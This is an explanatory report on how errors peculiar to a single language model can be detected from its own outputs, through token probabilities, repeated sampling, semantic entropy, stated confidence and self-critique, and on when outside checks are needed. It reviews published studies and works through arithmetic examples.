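# Errors Unique to One Language Model: What Its Own Outputs Can Detect and When External Safeguards Are Needed

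## What counts as an error, and what a model can use to find it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it first to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, then to follow instructions. The finished system can answer questions, write software or summarise a contract. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs.

Language models share some errors, but other errors are specific to one model, which gives a wrong answer where most other models, given the same input, do not. A person who uses only that model can check only its output for signs of the mistake. These signs include a low probability, an answer that changes when the question is repeated, and an admission of doubt. If the output has no such sign, finding the mistake requires an outside source, such as a second model, a document, a test or a person who knows the correct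 answer.

### From prompt to answer

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, its neural network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is part of the input, "Darwin" becomes the likely second. No step in this loop checks the answer against the outside world unless developers have attached a search engine or another tool.

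The simplest way to pick is to take the most probable token every time. Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, gives this rule, greedy decoding, as y(t) = argmax p(w | x, y(<t)): the token at step t is the w with the highest probability, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The alternative is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the draw strays from the favourite. The probability of token w is

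p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where z(w) is the network's raw score for w and the sum runs over all tokens v. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. As T approaches 0 the favourite takes everything, which is why people also call greedy choice "temperature 0".

Even at temperature 0, commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service, and batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. This can change which token the model picks only when the top two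 are nearly tied, but one changed token changes the input for every token after it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer.

Many current models reason at length in text they write before the answer. The same loop produces this text, which then becomes part of the input for the answer. A sound intermediate step makes a right answer more likely, but an error can carry through to the answer. Reasoning can improve accuracy considerably. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few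 pairs of coloured grids. The model solved 25% of them at low reasoning effort, 51% at medium and 72% at high.

### Wrong compared with what

An answer is wrong only relative to some standard. Researchers often call fluent text that is false or unsupported a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) says that anyone who claims that a model has hallucinated should first specify the reference world that settles what is true for the task, the part of that world the model could see, and the policy for resolving conflicts between sources. Specifying these is useful for errors in general.

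In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) separate errors that conflict with real-world facts from errors that conflict with the input, the instructions or the response's own logic. Their examples fall into four groups, according to what the output is checked against.

| Reference | An error against it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah | Anyone who knows the fact or can look it up |
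| A supplied document | The passage describes harm to marine life; the answer describes harm to recycling in cities | Anyone holding the document, which includes the model |
| A rule | 5 + 5 × 5 = 50 | Any person or program able to apply the rule |
| The user's intention | The user asks for an Arabic translation and gets another sentence about plastic | The user, and others as far as the prompt states the intention |

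The rows differ in what the model can use to check its output. It can reread a document in the prompt or redo a sum. To check a fact, it has only what it learned in training, and if it learned the fact wrong, it may well make the same error again. If the user never wrote down what they intended, the request is underspecified, and no one else, however capable, can check the output against that intention.

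Whether an output counts as an error can also depend on the reference used to check it. A faithful summary of an outdated leaflet matches the leaflet but misstates the current facts. In one of Alansari and Luqman's examples, a model correctly says that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may be accurate, but it isn't in the reference text, so a checker with only that text can't confirm it.

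### Three meanings of "unique"

"Unique to the model" can mean that people would not make the error. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which used word puzzles, people easily found words such as "data" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92% of the time. But models share this failing, so we learn little from it about any one model.

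The phrase can also mean that other models do not make the error. "Unique" should have this sense unless another is specified, because it determines whether comparing models can help. A model-specific error is a wrong output that one model gives and other models, given the same input, mostly do not. The definition includes "mostly" because, with enough models in the comparison, another will eventually make the same error.

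It can also mean that the model repeats the error on every run. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. They take the model's greedy answer, draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and count the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers mean the same thing. Two answers count as meaning the same thing if each entails the other.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) treat the same idea as a matter of degree. They split a model's error into squared bias (how far its average answer lies from the right one) and variance (how much its answers scatter), using at least 30 runs per question in most tests. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every run, all of its error is bias. The longer models reasoned, the more of their error came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors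 on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The closed models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all date from the first half of 2025.

An invented example shows how these meanings combine. Suppose somebody asks two models when the bridge at Orrin Vale opened. The town archive gives 1934. Model A answers 1943 with greedy decoding and in all 15 samples, while Model B answers 1934. A's error is model-specific because B doesn't make it, and self-consistent because A repeats it every time. It isn't especially strange, because a person might swap the same two digits. Someone who sees only A's answers would find no disagreement. Comparing them with B's answer reveals a conflict, and the archive shows which model is right.

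A model can give the same answer in 15 samples and still sometimes give a different one. If it gave a different answer 5% of the time, all 15 samples would still match in about 46% of trials, so "every run" refers only to the runs that someone tried.

### Signals in the model's own outputs

An observer with access only to model A can use four signals. The first is the probability of each token in the answer, which the model computes anyway, although some commercial services withhold it. An answer made of improbable tokens looks suspect. The second is whether the meaning of the answer changes when the model is asked the same question several times. The third is stated confidence, the number or phrase the model produces when a user asks how sure it is. The fourth is self-critique, in which the user gives the model its answer and asks whether it is right. One common version of self-critique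 uses the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

All four signals come from the same weights and much the same prompt. If training left 1943 in model A's weights, the model can assign it a high probability, repeat it, state it confidently and keep it after critiquing the answer. The signals can still be useful because many errors are less stable than this one, but they can't supply a fact missing from both the weights and the prompt.

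A model's activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, on the way to its token probabilities. Researchers can collect activations from answers already labelled right or wrong, train a small classifier on them (a probe), and use it to score new answers. Tan and colleagues test a probe alongside three detectors that rely on outputs. A probe may detect a difference that doesn't appear in the text, but it needs labelled answers and access to the activations, and an ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't have that access. Self-detection, which means flagging a likely error using only the model's own outputs, therefore excludes probes.

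### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a score for how suspect it looks. Suppose one of them has scored ten answers, four of them wrong.

| Score | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |

The usual summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answers scored 90 and 80 outscore all six right ones, the one scored 60 outscores five, and the one scored 10 outscores one. That makes 18 pairs out of 24, an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

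Acting on the scores requires a cut-off. If the check rejects everything above 55, it rejects three of the wrong answers and passes one, so its false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that it passes) is 25%. It also rejects one of the six right answers, for a false-rejection rate of about 17%. With a cut-off of 75, it passes every right answer but also half of the wrong ones. The wrong answer at 10 is the Orrin Vale case, an error that looks fine. To catch it, the check would also have to reject five of the six right answers, which the AUROC of 0.75 does not show.

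With the same two rates, a smaller share of the rejected answers are errors when the model makes fewer errors. If a model gets 12 of 1,200 answers wrong and the rates at the cut-off of 55 stay the same, the check rejects 9 of the 12 errors along with 198 correct answers. A reviewer would then find a real error in about one of every 23 rejected answers.

### Whether models err differently from people

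Schneier and Sanders (2025) give a general reason to worry about such errors in their IEEE Spectrum essay, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They argue that human mistakes come at the edges of a person's knowledge, cluster by topic, vary with tiredness, and often come with an "I don't know". LLM mistakes seem to occur at random times and are spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The model also sounds equally sure throughout. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge some similarities, such as that both people and models change their answers when a question is reworded.

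Studies mostly find that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear separation between the confidence models stated for right answers and for wrong ones. For some wrong answers, the models stated near-zero confidence when the answer came from the user but up to 60% when it was their own. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested how well confidence predicted correctness when two Gemma models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC was 0.51 to 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.62 to 0.66 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would decline to answer, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.94. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions,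 two models' stated probabilities matched the outcomes better than the human tester's did, while several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline. One human tester is a weak comparison, but the differences between models still matter when choosing one.

The essay's claim that errors don't cluster looks weaker. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple text filters caught 51.7% of the errors that one small Qwen model made when writing compiler code, and a single filter, which blocks three operators that don't exist, fired on 35% of them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts about 7,000 failures from 83 models into recurring types, but this is weaker evidence because any set of errors can be sorted into types. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong steps in students' and models' mathematics and found that the models' errors formed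 tight groups while the students' were scattered. This is the opposite of what the essay claims, although the models were instructed to imitate students, which may account for some of the tightness. Clusters like these lie within a task, so they are compatible with the essay's narrower point that a model's trouble with one subject gives little warning of trouble with another.

People and language models often make similar mistakes, so the claim that AI mistakes are an entirely different kind now seems too strong. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models everyday causal questions. The people scored 71%, and both groups had trouble with similar things. For example, when the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, both often miss that the soup gets colder. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to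 get it wrong again when it was repeated later, so self-consistent errors are not unique to models. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models also had trouble with similar items. People scored 48.7% on items that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on items that at least three quarters solved. Across the 38 models in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the share of errors that matched predicted human fallacies rose with the models' general ranking.

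People and models differ more on other tasks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions. The models' ratings matched students' results poorly (an average rank correlation of 0.28) and agreed better with one another. They predicted the models' own failures at close to chance. In one set-up of the digit-recall tests in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's.

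LeGris and colleagues gave people and models the same grid puzzles and compared both which puzzles they failed and what their errors looked like. People and models tended to fail on different puzzles: the rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. On puzzles that both got wrong, though, the errors could look much alike. Classifiers distinguishing human from machine errors reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77 for configurations less accurate than people, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for more accurate ones, which is not reliably above chance. This comparison of errors covers only those that a few edits to a correct program could reproduce, roughly half of the total, and the weirdest errors may well be in the other half. Studdiford and Lupyan's strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, resembled people less than weaker ones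 did. This need not contradict the finding that more accurate models' errors were harder to tell from human ones. The two models scored 90% and 87%, and a model that is right where people are wrong will match their results less closely, whatever its remaining errors look like.

### Detection, handling and mitigation

In their essay, Schneier and Sanders propose that researchers engineer models whose mistakes look more human and build new systems to catch the mistakes that LLMs tend to make. This report divides such work into mitigation, detection and handling. Mitigation means making errors rarer or less harmful without identifying which outputs are wrong. Detection means identifying a particular output as wrong or probably wrong. Handling means acting on a detected error before it does harm, by correcting, withholding, asking or undoing.

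An error must be detected before it can be handled. Self-correction, in which a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one without outside feedback, tends to get stuck at detection. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM), Ryo Kamoi of Penn State, who had surveyed the research with colleagues, called detection the bottleneck. The successes they found often came from tasks with an obvious answer, where errors were easy to see.

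## What repeated answers and token probabilities reveal

The simplest way to look for an error without outside help is to ask the model the same question several times. It should give the same answer each time if it has learned the fact. If it hasn't, it will usually still answer, but its answers should vary when many wrong ones are about equally plausible. Self-consistency voting relies on the same assumption. It draws several samples and returns the most common answer, because correct samples are expected to agree while incorrect ones are spread across different answers.

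*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares voting, which picks the most common answer among a model's samples, with perplexity, a score based on token probabilities. It proves that voting does at least as well in an idealised case where every wrong line of reasoning ends in a different answer. If a model repeatedly reaches the same wrong answer, the proof no longer applies, and agreement among its samples could mean either that it has learned the fact or that it keeps making the same mistake.

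### Semantic entropy

Differences in wording make repeated answers harder to compare. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured disagreement between meanings. Their program first samples several answers to the question, ten in the main tests. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which a language model or a smaller entailment classifier decides. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups:

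SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. The simplest version just counts samples, so it needs only the text, and it performed about as well as the version that uses the model's probabilities.

Suppose ten samples for the opening date of the Orrin Vale bridge split into seven for 1943, two for 1934 and one for 1939. The entropy of this split is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats. Ten identical dates would give 0, because ln 1 = 0, whether they were all 1934, which is correct, or all 1943, which is wrong. The score of 0.80 marks the question as one to check, but it doesn't identify the right answer, which appeared only twice here.

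Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old. The grouping step also makes mistakes. When some samples gave 1998 as the launch date of a television service and others gave 1 October 1998, the program treated the answers as disagreeing.

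Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered G12D. They exclude from this claim errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Their tests still included such errors, so the 0.79 is an average over both kinds of error.

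### Token probabilities

Token probabilities take less computation to use than repeated answers because they need only one response, but they are affected by wording and length as well as uncertainty about the answer. A model can split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when there is no uncertainty about the city, and in a long response most tokens aren't part of the answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model wrote about 602 tokens per response, only one of which was the chosen letter. The average entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole response and 0.2237 over everything except the letter, so a detector that uses this average measures how predictable the prose is.

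The probability of the answer letter alone doesn't help much either. Bahuguna found that even in samples that disagreed with the model's most common answer to a question, the chosen letter typically beat the next best by at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already settled the answer before the model reached the letter. Across the whole benchmark, this margin differed slightly between right and wrong answers, exceeding 10 nats for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong samples for the same question. On this evidence, the margin might help in choosing which questions to review, but it is a poor guide to which of several conflicting answers to trust.

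Repeated sampling can reveal doubt that token probabilities miss. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small Qwen model chose option D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which looks like certainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, and the right answer was B. The example needs some caution, because sampling should almost always return a letter with a probability close to 1. The samples presumably came from different settings or followed different text.

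*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) offers firmer evidence from eight open models on five benchmarks. Entropy at the answer tokens had an AUROC that ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 for the same model, depending on the benchmark. Entropy over eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model, so it is the better signal when there is enough compute for the extra samples.

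### Errors that repeat

Tan and colleagues tested how well these signals work when the model repeats its mistake. They call an error inconsistent if it isn't self-consistent. They counted both kinds of error in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from two datasets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia).

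Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. So a larger model is wrong less often, but resampling is less likely to expose its remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions.

Tan and colleagues ran the detection tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Mistral 12B. They built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, one where all the errors were inconsistent and one where all were self-consistent. The first two columns of results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The last column gives the range over all four models and both sets of questions.

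| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-critique (probability of "True") | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy drops from the best of the three output-based detectors to the worst. Its score can fall below 0.5 because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about 0, while some correct answers vary slightly and so seem more likely to be wrong than the error.

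The test's design partly guarantees this result, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, then scored them with a detector that measures disagreement. Token probability has much the same problem, since a short answer that a model repeats every time must also be probable. The drops for self-critique and the probe are more informative because neither method measures repetition directly. They suggest that self-consistent errors are harder to tell from correct answers even in the model's activations, which is why Tan and colleagues added a second model.

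The number of errors that count as self-consistent also depends on the sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5 for the 15 samples. If a model at temperature 1 gives one wrong single-token answer 80% of the time and one other answer 20% of the time, all 15 samples would match on the wrong answer in about 4% of trials. At 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 94%, and all 15 would match on it in about 40% of trials. At a higher temperature, some self-consistent errors would therefore vary across samples, but so would more of the right answers.

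### Voting when wrong answers agree

If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting over repeated samples makes the result less likely to be right. For example, if each sample has a 40% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over 64 samples is right only about 20% of the time.

Bahuguna tested two small models on GPQA Diamond and found that voting over 64 samples, compared with taking one, lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. Llama's result is the weaker of the two because its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from pure guessing.

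Neither model was trained to reason at length, though many current models are. Reasoning models also tend to differ from other models in size and training data, so simply comparing the two kinds can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can reason first or answer directly with the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The problems came from three sets of open-answer mathematics questions and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

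To measure whether wrong answers pile up, Althoubi used a collision index. If n samples for a problem are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

C is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random have the same answer. If six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of them give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20, then C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.40. C would be 1 if all six gave 12, and 0 if all six differed.

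The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). The increase ranged from 0.035 to 0.431, with a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 32B model's index rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Individual comparisons are noisy, and four of the ten 95% intervals for the increase include zero. The evidence for an increase is the consistent direction across all ten comparisons, though they come from only two sets of weights.

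Althoubi checked whether the index rose only because the reasoning mode gets fewer problems wrong and the hard ones left over happen to have one tempting wrong answer. On problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median increase of 0.124. Position bias, a tendency to favour certain option letters, can't easily explain the rise either, because the weights and the options were the same in both modes. Reasoning also roughly halved the number of distinct answers on the open-ended sets, but this is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer wrong answers to count.

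Althoubi's result seems to conflict with the finding of Hägele and colleagues that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors. But they compared longer reasoning with shorter, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none. Althoubi also cites a study in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers scatter more. Some reasoning may make a model's answers more consistent and too much may make them less so, but no single experiment here covers the full range of reasoning lengths.

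Reasoning may make the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also leaves fewer of them. Voting rarely changes the outcome when most samples are already right, so the important measure is the share of problems with fewer than half their samples right. With reasoning on, that share fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

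Agreement among repeated answers also remained a good detector of errors overall. For the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was 0.805 to 0.939 with reasoning on and 0.869 to 0.956 with it off. These figures are far higher than those for self-consistent errors alone because they cover all the models' errors, including the many where repeated answers differed.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to votes from samples in which the model seems more confident. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

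Turning reasoning on can reverse the direction of a confidence signal. In a formula fitted to six signals for the 8B model, a higher probability at the answer token counted towards the answer being right with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. The 32B model showed no reversal. A developer who sets a confidence threshold in one mode should therefore test it again before using it in the other.

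### How well agreement predicts accuracy

For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that does not reason at length, high agreement among repeated answers was barely informative about correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew from three sizes of the model. The participants took 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Ding defined agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer.

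Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all twelve conditions, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its error rate over all GPQA results was 52%, so keeping only the high-agreement answers would have lowered it by about four percentage points. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but the same filter would have lowered its error rate more, from 48% to 36%.

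Some of the agreement was on the option letter rather than the content of the answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although the margins of error are wide. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 35% of questions with the mini model and 56% with the larger one. Changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer can therefore expose some errors that don't show up when the same prompt is repeated.

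Multiple-choice tests also limit every signal of this kind because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses uniformly at random. With accuracy a and chance rate c, such a model knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on four-option questions, so K is about 18%, which implies that more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which caps the AUROC at 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is modest but should be judged against that cap rather than against 1.

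Ding's 48% is best read as a warning about one model on one hard test. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the error rate. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (0.89 against 0.82) at the same accuracy of 48%. The other differences were too small to be significant in a sample that size.

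In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test whether a fixed preference among the answers to each question would be enough to make wrong samples agree. They estimated that preference from other runs on the same question, simulated independent draws from it, and measured how often the draws agreed. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement, but those samples came from a different procedure, so the gap between GPT-4.1 and the open models is hard to interpret.

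If a model repeats an answer mostly because of a fixed preference, each extra sample is another draw from the same lopsided distribution. A hundred samples would measure the preference more precisely than ten, but they wouldn't show whether the preferred answer is wrong. Stopping once the answers agree can still save money. In Ding's simulations, a program that did this used 60% fewer samples and made no more errors.

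### Which errors scatter exposes

Variation among repeated answers reveals errors when the model has no settled answer, such as a detail it makes up differently each time, but not when it keeps giving the same wrong answer because of a misremembered date, a common misconception or a faulty step. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but both averages were close to zero.

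Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, but newer ones have the same problem. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, using several rewordings of each question rather than repeated samples. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models got about nine in ten questions right, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

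At these rates, a consistency filter could at best reduce the share of wrong answers from 10% to about 6%. Out of 1,000 questions, such a model would get about 100 wrong, and 60 of those wrong answers would pass the filter, along with at most 900 right ones.

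## What a model finds when it judges its own answer

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, repeating the question won't expose the error, but asking the model to check its answer might. A simple argument against this is that the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict. Whatever caused the error is still there during the check, so the verdict will repeat it.

A model checks its answer with the same weights that produced it, but the cause of an error may not carry over to the check. If the model learned a date wrong, it will still have it wrong during the check. But some errors come from how the model reached its answer, and it may work through the question differently when checking.

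### Recalling, recognising and checking

People can fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are similar. A model has to retrieve a fact from the question alone when it answers, but when it checks, it has the finished answer in its input and can assess how well that answer fits the question. Suppose model A, which dates the opening of the Orrin Vale bridge to 1943, also learned that soldiers crossed it in 1940. That fact may not stop it from writing 1943, but once the date is in the input, the conflict may be enough for it to reject the answer.

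Checking can also be easier than solving. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a search, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and a mistake in the search needn't recur in the multiplication. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a different procedure avoids the cause of an error. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It reads the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one. R1 is a different model, so this doesn't prove that V3 could have caught its own mistake.

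Neither point helps much with an isolated fact such as a birthday. No short calculation can check the date, so a model that never learned it must rely on whatever other information it has about the person.

### A link between generating errors and judging them

Kalai and colleagues also proved an inequality that connects the two abilities. It applies to base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but haven't yet had any training to follow instructions. The proof imagines a test called Is-It-Valid (IIV). Half of its items are valid statements from the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The model "accepts" a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

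err ≥ 2 × err(IIV) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err(IIV) is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the cut-off as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution they make up.

The proof adds the share of errors the model accepts to the share of valid statements it rejects. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the model's probability of generating an accepted error. The model's total probability on rejected statements, whether valid or not, must be at least the share of valid statements it rejects, minus the gap δ. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|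 of that total, and the rest must be on rejected errors. The two shares add up to twice the misclassification rate, because errors and valid statements each make up half of the test.

Suppose a base model knows the birthdays of 80% of a group and, for everyone else, assigns equal probability to all 365 dates. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model classifies every date correctly for the people it knows. For the others, each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects the right date along with the wrong ones. It therefore misclassifies half of the test items about these people, or 10% of the whole test. If δ is 0, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

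The inequality implies that a base model that judges badly must also generate errors. The converse doesn't follow, so a model that generates errors may still judge well, and the inequality doesn't support the argument against self-judgement. Kalai and colleagues treat generation as the harder task, because producing a valid statement means implicitly ruling out the invalid ones.

The test doesn't show that self-judgement works either. Its errors are random, but a model checking its own work faces errors it generated, often because it assigned them a high probability. If model A gives the wrong answer 1943 a probability of 80%, the cut-off will accept it. The test also uses a probability, which isn't the same as the verdict a model writes when asked whether its answer is right.

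The result assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data do, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to increase the model's errors. The inequality also gives only a weak bound when δ is large. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but later training can raise it again. The inequality doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors.

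### Early tests of self-correction

The first careful experiments suggested that self-correction did more harm than good. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, for up to two rounds. They compared this with an earlier method that used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

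| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

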